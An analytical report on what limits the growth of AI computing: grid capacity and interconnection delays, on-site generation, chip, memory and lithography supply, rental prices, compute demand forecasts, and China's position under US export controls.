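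PJM, the largest American grid operator, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, counts only part of a plant's rated capacity as firm. According to CSIS, it counts 95 per cent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. Replacing a gigawatt of coal with a gigawatt of solar therefore leaves total rated capacity unchanged but cuts firm capacity from 0.84 gigawatts to 0.13. Matching the coal's firm capacity with solar alone would take about 6.5 gigawatts of panels. Because of this gap between rated and firm capacity, American rated capacity could grow by 172 gigawatts after 2010 while firm capacity, by CSIS's rough calculation, stagnated or even fell.

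What matters to a new data centre is headroom:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{firm supply} - \text{peak demand} - \text{required reserve}.$$

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, modelled headroom for each part of the country and found that it was close to zero and would turn negative by 2027. They work at Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, which sells such forecasts. They expect the country to add barely 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year in the near term, while new data centres alone need about 21 gigawatts in 2026. By their figures, PJM's auction for 2027–28 already fell roughly 6.5 gigawatts short of the capacity it wanted to buy. Negative headroom means that an operator can't accept another large customer without keeping a smaller reserve than its rules require. That doesn't in itself mean blackouts, so the limit is partly a decision about acceptable risk.

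The shortage also varies by region. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, whereas SemiAnalysis found that electricity futures in Texas had moved only a few per cent over a year despite a comparable building boom. The two markets work differently, so the contrast isn't a precise measure of scarcity, but it suggests that the shortage isn't uniform across the country.

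### Why a connection takes years

Before a power plant can join the grid, the operator simulates the network at peak demand with the plant attached and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to continue. If it does, another study determines how to physically connect the plant, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. The median wait was under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Data centres go through a separate but similar queue.

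Joining the queue has long been cheap, and places go to whoever asks first, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes for one project in several locations. They have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests they made since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of the projects behind it, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

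Texas has an especially inflated queue. By April 2026, large customers had asked its grid operator, ERCOT, for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the highest demand it has ever served. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classes 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand there as phantom. Queue length is therefore a poor guide to how much power AI needs, although real projects still have to wait behind phantom ones.

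Clearing the queue would not be enough. In PJM, projects totalling about 57 gigawatts have passed their studies, but since 2020 developers have dropped about 24 gigawatts that already had signed agreements. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this largely to refused permits, late equipment and failed financing. Gas turbines and the transformers that raise a power plant's output to grid voltage now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted delivery times of three to five years for one small transformer component, the tap-changer bushing. New factories also take years to open. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced an American plant in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028. S&P Global expects the power crunch to be worst through 2028 and 2029, when supply begins to catch up.

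| What the developer waits for | Recent wait | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years or less | Epoch AI |
| Gas turbine or power-plant transformer | 3–4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Efficient (combined-cycle) gas plant, from planning to operation | 4–6 years in some regions | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |
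| Grid connection in several metropolitan areas | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

Skilled labour is also scarce. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at its peak, according to the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Patel. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, in a country with roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel called labour "a humongous constraint", but expects factories in Asia to ship large sections of data centres ready to plug in. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that moving the mechanical and electrical work into factories cuts on-site labour by about 63 per cent, which would reduce the 400,000 to about 150,000, plus the factory workers.

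### How much power the frontier needs

Epoch AI estimates that a site drawing one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. According to its *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates implies that the sites get about 43 per cent more computing from each watt every year, which fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more efficient a year. Better chips therefore offset a good part of the growth in computing, but far from all of it.

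The best-known forecast for individual training runs is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI. It puts the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts, up from a little over 0.1 gigawatts in 2025. The method is simple. If compute per run grows by a factor $G_C$ each year, computing per unit of energy by $G_E$ and the length of a run by $G_D$, then power grows by

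$$G_P = \frac{G_C}{G_E \times G_D}.$$

Longer training runs need less power because they spread the same work over more days. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, energy efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.38-fold, roughly the historical rates, power grows about 2.3-fold a year. But many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer. If run length grows only 1.15-fold a year, power has to grow about 2.8-fold to keep compute on trend.

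Epoch AI acknowledges that developers could also respond by using less compute than the trend implies. They could spread a run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done, so a 10-gigawatt run would not need 10 gigawatts in one place. The forecast also covers only demand and does not model whether anyone can supply that much power by 2030.

Training is only part of the load. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the United States will have more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, and Anthropic expected the country to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

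### Generating power on site

The main argument against ranking electricity as the tightest limit is that data centres can generate their own power instead of waiting for the grid. This is called "behind the meter" generation because it happens on the customer's side of the utility's meter. When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines.

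Patel thinks other companies will do the same on a huge scale. Only three manufacturers make the large turbines for the most efficient gas plants, but developers can also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-type piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Patel expects each of these to provide tens of gigawatts, and hundreds in total. They all cost more than a large gas plant, but Patel thinks the extra cost hardly matters and that "the supply chains are just way simpler than chips".

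The arithmetic supports Patel on cost. A large gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel would accept up to $3,500 for power that is available sooner, a difference of $2 billion for a gigawatt. The same interview puts the rent on a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so the more expensive plant pays for itself if it gets the site running about two months sooner. Patel also estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

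This shows that high prices will not stop the largest buyers. Power could still matter a great deal, because an input's share of costs understates its effect when supply is rationed. The remaining question is whether those buyers can get power sooner by paying more.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, but expect only about three gigawatts of computing capacity to run on such power by the end of 2026. They estimate that a power plant for a data centre without a grid connection costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. That is well above Patel's figure, probably in part because a site without grid backup needs spare generators.

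Air permits are one obstacle. A simple-cycle gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant of about 259 megawatts would reach that threshold if it ran all year with fairly good emission controls. A plant powering a gigawatt campus would far exceed it unless the developer split the project, limited its hours or used cleaner equipment.

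Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a campus for OpenAI, ran into most of these problems. The developer applied for two gas plants with emission caps just below 250 tons each, and state officials replied that they could not enforce limits so close to that threshold. In April 2026 the developer switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline due in August 2026 did not yet have an approved route. Knuhtsen and colleagues predicted in June that the campus would have no power until 2029. By September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027. Both teams work for SemiAnalysis, so the gap of about two years between their forecasts gives a fair idea of how uncertain such dates are.

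Running without a grid also takes more than buying enough engines. The power drawn by thousands of chips training together can jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI had to install 150 megawatts of batteries at Memphis to smooth the load. Solar panels and batteries avoid the pipeline and most of the air permits, but their electronics deliver too little current in a short circuit to trip ordinary circuit breakers reliably. An off-grid solar site therefore needs special equipment.

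SemiAnalysis still forecasts more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power at American data centres by 2028. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that Tim Hade of Voltus considers that timeline a fantasy and expects flexible use of the grid to matter more over the next three to five years. Voltus sells that flexibility and SemiAnalysis sells data on the on-site market, so neither is neutral. The jump from three gigawatts to 40 in two years looks ambitious given the record so far, even with the equipment on order.

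### Using the grid's spare hours

A data centre that switches off, or runs on batteries, during the few hours of highest demand each year adds nothing to the peak and can use capacity that is otherwise idle. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new load within their existing peaks if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by an average of 0.25 per cent, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. Patel similarly argues that enough batteries and rarely used power plants to cover the peaks would free about a fifth of a one-terawatt grid, or 200 gigawatts.

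AI companies may find such terms unusually easy to accept. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for only 99 per cent uptime and have no backup generators. That target allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, four times what the Duke estimate requires. An operator might still object to a utility choosing the hours, especially during a busy working day.

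The obstacles are mostly transmission limits and regulation. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission limits, so some of their 76 gigawatts may be in places where no line can carry it. Patel concedes that the regulation is "not easy". ERCOT lets new power plants connect before network upgrades are complete if they agree to cut output when lines are full, and Works in Progress credits this for much of ERCOT's speed. Other American grids offer something similar, but developers have requested the slower, guaranteed service for 87 per cent of the capacity in those grids' queues, because plants without it lose the payments for being available at peak times.

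### Signs of a true power shortage

Unused new chips would be the clearest sign that electricity is the tightest limit. The evidence for them is mainly remarks such as Nadella's about Microsoft's inventory and CSIS's similar claim about the large cloud companies, both from 2025. More recent reports suggest that new chips are not sitting unused. SpaceX could not find even old machines to rent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost immediately, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Jassy's remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only installed chips, which already have power, and not chips in warehouses. The same month, Jassy said that both electricity and memory were in short supply, according to Mint's *Amazon AWS cloud capacity sold out through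 2027*.

A power shortage could also limit AI progress without leaving any chips idle, because a company that expects to have power for only 800 chips will order only 800. If most buyers were limiting their orders for this reason, chipmakers would have spare capacity. But TSMC reported in October that it had checked whether its customers had the electricity and still could not meet demand. Musk's prediction of surplus chips by the end of 2026 therefore looks wrong for the industry as a whole, though it may hold for particular companies.

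The use of old chips offers another test of whether electricity is the tightest limit. If hardware becomes 40 per cent more efficient each year, a chip three years newer does about 2.7 times as much work with the same electricity. An operator with plenty of new chips and too little power should therefore unplug its old ones and give their electricity to the new ones. Instead, H100s rent for more than they did when new, and Patel reports that customers are signing new long-term contracts for them as the original ones end. Some H100s may be running only because their buildings would be slow to convert for new chips. An ordinary server rack draws 25 to 40 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws about 150 and needs liquid cooling, so old buildings often can't take them. But the continued use of H100s is easier to explain if new chips are scarce too.

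Delays to data centres would be further evidence that electricity is the tightest limit. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported figures that led other outlets to claim that half of the American data centres due that year faced delay or cancellation (for example, Wilkins, 2026, *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*). Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the figures covered mostly speculative projects, including some that local opponents had blocked at the planning stage. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about one per cent in six months. This is good evidence against a sudden crisis but weaker evidence that there is spare power, since a forecast that already assumes slow connections won't change when connections turn out to be slow.

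The clearest evidence for the electricity case is what people pay to avoid waiting. By one industry estimate, land for data centres costs about $75,000 an acre without power and $1.67 million with it. Buyers have also paid 16 per cent above the contract price to take over another buyer's place in the queue for a gas turbine, or 46 per cent with all costs included, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The difference in land prices overstates the value of avoiding the wait, because part of it pays for the substation, the permits and the risk that the connection never comes. These prices are strong evidence that power at a definite place and date is scarce. They do not show that power is scarcer than chips, because a developer with chips on order would pay heavily for a live site even if the chips had been harder to get.

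## The case that chips and memory are the tightest limit

Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the supply of chips, rather than of power or buildings, will limit AI computing until at least 2030. He said a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months. The main shortage within chip production changes as suppliers catch up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory after that. Patel expects it to be factory space in 2026 and 2027, and ASML's lithography machines from about 2028.

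### Processors

In 2024 and 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced processor wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. Epoch AI considers processors a softer constraint in those years because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

They have much less room to do so now, because nearly all of them are moving their AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at the same time. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an article for Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that AI will take just under 60 per cent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. TSMC can't quickly make more because it lacks space for more machines in its cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. In March, Chiam and colleagues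 expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. They attribute this to late investment, since the AI boom began in late 2022 but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

TSMC is now spending heavily. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company raises its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion and promises another $100 billion for Arizona. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building or equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five.

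Little of this will help soon. Wei still saw a large gap between supply and demand in October, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). According to UDN's summary of the same call, TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027 at its second Arizona factory, in the first half of 2028 at a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, and in 2028 at its second factory in Japan. An entirely new process takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production. A foundry has an interest in talking up demand, but TSMC is also investing tens of billions of dollars of its own money to meet it.

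### Packaging and memory

Packaging has been easier to expand. In TSMC's version, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that wires them together. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, and other companies can do similar work. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some chips, and Google and Amazon are adopting an alternative from Intel. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20 per cent in early 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year. Some of the remaining shortfall is deliberate, because TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for processors it can't make.

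Memory is a harder problem. The stacks are made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and stacking matters because a processor has only a limited length of edge along which to attach memory. A stack of the latest type takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of that edge and transfers 2,048 bits about ten billion times a second. At eight bits to the byte, that comes to

$$\frac{2048 \times 10^{10}}{8} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12}$$

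bytes per second, or roughly 2.5 terabytes. By Patel's figures, ordinary DRAM in the same space would manage between a fortieth and a twentieth of that, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

This speed uses a lot of silicon. Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is rising towards four. Patel counts 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors and 170,000 wafers of DRAM for a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

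The three big memory makers were slow to expand because they had recently been losing money. According to Patel, memory prices were so low in 2023 that the companies stopped building factories, and they did not start again until the AI boom had pushed prices up. New factories take about two years to build, so Patel expects no meaningful extra factory space until late 2027 or 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron has suggested it can supply only half to two-thirds of the demand it expects from key customers. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the ASML machines to equip them. If the reports are right, these offers are better evidence of a shortage than suppliers' statements about their own orders.

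High prices for ordinary DRAM have also made the problem worse by weakening memory makers' incentive to switch wafers to high-bandwidth memory. High-bandwidth memory used to be more profitable, but by March 2026 ordinary DRAM was about as profitable or more so, because its price had soared while most high-bandwidth memory was selling at prices fixed in earlier contracts.

### How many lithography machines a gigawatt needs

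Processor and memory factories both depend on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Inside each one, a laser hits falling droplets of tin, which give off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct the light onto a patterned mask, which reflects the pattern towards the wafer. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 of these exposures, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips need 1.1 million. Memory and supporting chips raise the total to about two million. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which gives

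$$75 \times 0.9 \times 8760 \approx 590{,}000$$

exposures a year. A gigawatt of chips therefore takes the yearly output of about three and a half machines.

Patel estimates that chipmakers own 250 to 300 machines and that ASML will deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

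ASML can't easily double production. The light source comes from San Diego and another major module from Connecticut. Each machine also needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people do this work. Patel also blames disbelief, because each company in the chain expects a little less growth than its customers do and expands accordingly. Money is not the obstacle. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, so buyers could pay ASML far more without adding much to their total costs.

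In July, TSMC said that it worked with toolmakers well in advance and did not foresee "any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans", but Patel's complaint is that those plans are too small. In October, ASML said that customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026). Early orders suggest that chipmakers expect a queue, but they also give ASML and its suppliers a reason to expand faster than Patel assumes.

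A bigger problem with ranking ASML first is that AI companies may not have enough money to use all the output its machines allow. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion. Even if AI got only half of that output, it would cost $5 trillion a year. ASML will therefore be the tightest limit in 2030 only if AI companies can raise several times what they spend today. Patel's estimate also leaves out improvements in the machines' speed. A planned type of DRAM with vertically stacked cells would need fewer exposures per bit, but it probably won't arrive before the end of the decade.

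### Growth in supply and rental prices

Epoch AI's *AI chips* tracks the supply of chips in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala has also estimated how much more computing each dollar buys. Their latest figures, with others from Epoch AI, are these:

| Measure | Change | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | Up about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | October 2026 |
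| Capacity for running AI agents | Up 4.6-fold in a year | November 2026 |
| Capacity of Google's chips shipped per quarter by its partner Broadcom | Doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents | November 2026 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips bought | Up 49% a year since 2023 | August 2026 |
| Memory's share of chip component costs | From 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 | May 2026 |
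| Hourly rental price of AI chips | Up about 30% in 2026 | May 2026 |

Sales of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, so the present rate is much slower. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin. Memory's share of costs is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for late 2025 is 54 to 73 per cent if every component's cost is at an extreme. Part of the rise in memory's share comes from fitting more memory to each chip.

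Rental prices are the strongest sign of scarcity. Computing hardware normally loses value quickly because each new generation does more work for the money. Patel calculates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026. Instead, some AI developers signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. The supply of chips more than doubles each year, so rising prices mean that demand is growing even faster, though part of the shortage could be in power rather than chips.

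### The compute-crunch estimate

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compares supply and demand more directly, measuring both in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. It estimates supply as the number of tokens that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could process if they ran only Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

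A model first reads a request, which mostly takes calculation, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which mostly takes fetching data from memory. A rack of chips can do the two jobs at once for different users, so the slower job sets the pace. For $B$ simultaneous users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the time in milliseconds is about

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B).$$

The rack spends the fixed 869 milliseconds repeatedly loading the model from memory. Even within a single rack, the bottleneck can shift from memory to processors as users are added. With fewer than 869 users, memory is the limit, and the rack can serve more people with little added delay. With more than 869, the processors are the limit, and extra users only make everyone wait longer.

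Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 tests and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated calculation speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. At those speeds, the chips installed at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second for the short requests above, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when AI agents work on large programs. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

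Epoch AI's figures for demand are rougher. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, matched the heavy use at Apple and Meta, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. For short requests, supply was still five times the highest estimate of demand, but at those rates demand would catch up in about 18 months. For the longest requests, demand may already have exceeded supply.

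The tenfold figure is the weakest part of this argument. It counts every token equally, although a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model. If customers are moving to smaller models, demand for computing is growing more slowly than demand for tokens. Providers also cut many prices during the period, which would have increased use. The November figure for agents is more encouraging about supply, since 4.6-fold growth is well above 3.4-fold, but it is still less than half of tenfold. A shortage therefore looks likely, though its timing is very uncertain.

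This kind of shortage affects customers first, through higher prices and tighter usage limits. It slows research only if a developer gives customers chips that its researchers would have used. In March, Patel calculated that Anthropic would need four more gigawatts by the end of the year to serve its expected new customers, with no increase for research. At the time, Anthropic had roughly two to two and a half gigawatts.

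### The headroom argument

Frontier developers have avoided much of the shortage by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's installed capacity tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that this can't last. If frontier developers start with a share $s_0$ and their capacity grows by a factor $G_F$ each year while the world's grows by $G_W$, their share after $t$ years is

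$$s(t) = s_0\left(\frac{G_F}{G_W}\right)^t.$$

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, depending partly on how long buyers take to install them. If they started from 20 per cent and their capacity grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent within five. If the world's capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world in less than three and a half years.

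Frontier developers' spending on computing is still growing fast. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal gives Anthropic more computing without any new chips. But xAI is also a frontier developer, so the deal doesn't reduce the supply of chips outside the frontier that these companies could still draw on.

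Once the headroom is gone, frontier developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply, and the limit becomes partly one of money. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost one per cent of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys 49 per cent more computing than it did the year before. Multiplying the two gives

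$$1.7 \times 1.49 \approx 2.5,$$

which matches the measured growth in chip sales. Fourfold growth would require spending to rise by a factor of $4/1.49$, or about 2.7, every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

Even at today's slower growth rate, spending would reach about $5 trillion in 2030. The companies paying for it are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

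The limit on money would slow growth rather than stop it. If spending stayed flat at $1 trillion, better chips would still increase the computing capacity added each year by about half. The argument also assumes that AI earns too little to pay for faster expansion. That assumption is less safe than it would be in most industries, because Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. However, very few companies can keep up such growth for long.

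### Chinese developers as a natural experiment

US export controls show what happens when capable developers can't freely buy the best processors and high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024, just before a new round of restrictions, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million memory stacks to Chinese customers. By Epoch AI's count, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

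The gap in performance is much smaller. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so comparing open and closed models gives a fair idea of how far China trails. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the leading open model. The compute-crunch estimate suggests a longer lag. In May, it put Kimi K2.6's score close to what OpenAI's GPT-5 had achieved the previous August.

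The formula for a one-off loss of compute gives a rough estimate of China's lag. The American share is 7.2 times the Chinese one, so if compute grows fourfold a year, China's lag in compute is $\ln 7.2/\ln 4$ years, or 17 months. If algorithms also improve threefold a year in both countries, the lag in capability falls to between nine and ten months. Most measured lags are shorter, which suggests that chips matter less than their scarcity implies.

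But the calculation leaves out help that Chinese developers have had. They have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so benefited from computing that somebody else paid for. They have also obtained smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, where customs records would count them towards another country. And national totals are a poor guide to what any one laboratory has, since much of the American capacity serves advertising and other business.

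Patel expects the gap to widen. Developers increasingly sell finished work instead of showing a model's reasoning, which gives imitators less to learn from, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power far faster than Chinese laboratories. The four-month lag was slightly longer than in October 2025, which fits this prediction but is too small a change to confirm it. Export controls may limit Chinese companies' ability to serve customers more than their ability to build models, because Anthropic's revenue in March already depended on about $50 billion of equipment. So far, the experiment suggests that a severe chip shortage delays a developer by months rather than years, at least while it can learn from rivals who have more chips.

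### Stretching the supply

If chips were sitting idle for lack of power, that would undermine the whole case, but there is little recent evidence of this. A more serious objection is that AI companies can take wafers from other products. High memory prices are already reducing phone sales, which frees some capacity at TSMC. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for phones in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, those wafers would provide about two gigawatts of computing capacity. That would help, but it is small compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add this year.

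Memory offers a similar gain. A one-quarter fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal in bits to nearly 80 per cent of this year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. But high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would add supply equal to only about 20 to 27 per cent of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect sales to fall by just 10 to 15 per cent, and think that memory makers have already planned for it. Reallocation is also limited because once AI uses 86 per cent of a manufacturing process's capacity, it can't take much more.

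Custom chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for themselves, ease the physical shortage less than their sales suggest, because they come from the same TSMC factories as Nvidia's and need the same memory. When Google asked for more chips in late 2025, Patel says, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. Custom chips do more to ease the limit on money, since a company that designs its own doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

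Older factories are another possible source of AI chips. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested using TSMC's 7-nanometre lines, which would put less demand on ASML's newest machines. Patel replied that large models run across many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so smaller and weaker chips lose more speed than their specifications suggest. As evidence, Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times faster than the earlier Hopper generation. But TSMC makes both on much the same process, so most of that gain must come from better design and networking. Patel accepts that some of those improvements would carry over to older factories, so these factories are a stronger option than they first appear.

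Developers could also get more from their existing chips by running models more slowly. Patel thinks Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus model to a quarter or a fifth of its current level by running it at about half the speed, because each chip would then serve many more users at once. Anthropic doesn't sell such a service, which Patel says is because customers with valuable work want it done quickly. A worse chip shortage would give companies a strong reason to offer one for less urgent work, such as overnight jobs.

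## The case that research and operations set the pace

About 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90 per cent went into experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A developer's progress therefore depends heavily on which experiments it chooses and how well it runs them. A team that needs 10 trials to find a better training method can find it as quickly as a rival that has twice the chips but needs 20 trials.

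Someone can accept that chips are scarce and still rank research and operations first. New chips add nothing to AI progress until people install them, decide what to run on them and check the results.

### What researchers name as limits

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, and most of the others were academics.

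| Point raised | Number of interviews |
|---|---|
| At least one possible constraint on automating AI research | 16 |
| Limited compute | 11 |
| Too little data, or data of poor quality | 5 |
| A gap between having good ideas and carrying them out | 15 |
| A choice between using compute for research and selling it to customers | 10 |

One researcher at a frontier developer called human time "a very key constraint on progress", but expected the constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers. Two others thought AI systems would generate ideas easily but have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad.

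The interviews provide a useful list of researchers' worries, but the number of times each one came up is a poor basis for ranking them. Compute came up more than twice as often as data, which seems to favour the chip case. However, the interviewers asked what might hold back the automation of AI research rather than what slows a laboratory today. The conversations were also open-ended, so a researcher who didn't mention a constraint may still have believed in it.

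### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

A laboratory that is short of chips can make up for it by hiring more researchers, or by using AI systems to do their work, if researchers can replace compute. Otherwise, the extra researchers will mostly wait for experiments. In the substitution formula introduced earlier, $\sigma$ is high when researchers and compute replace each other easily and near zero when they don't.

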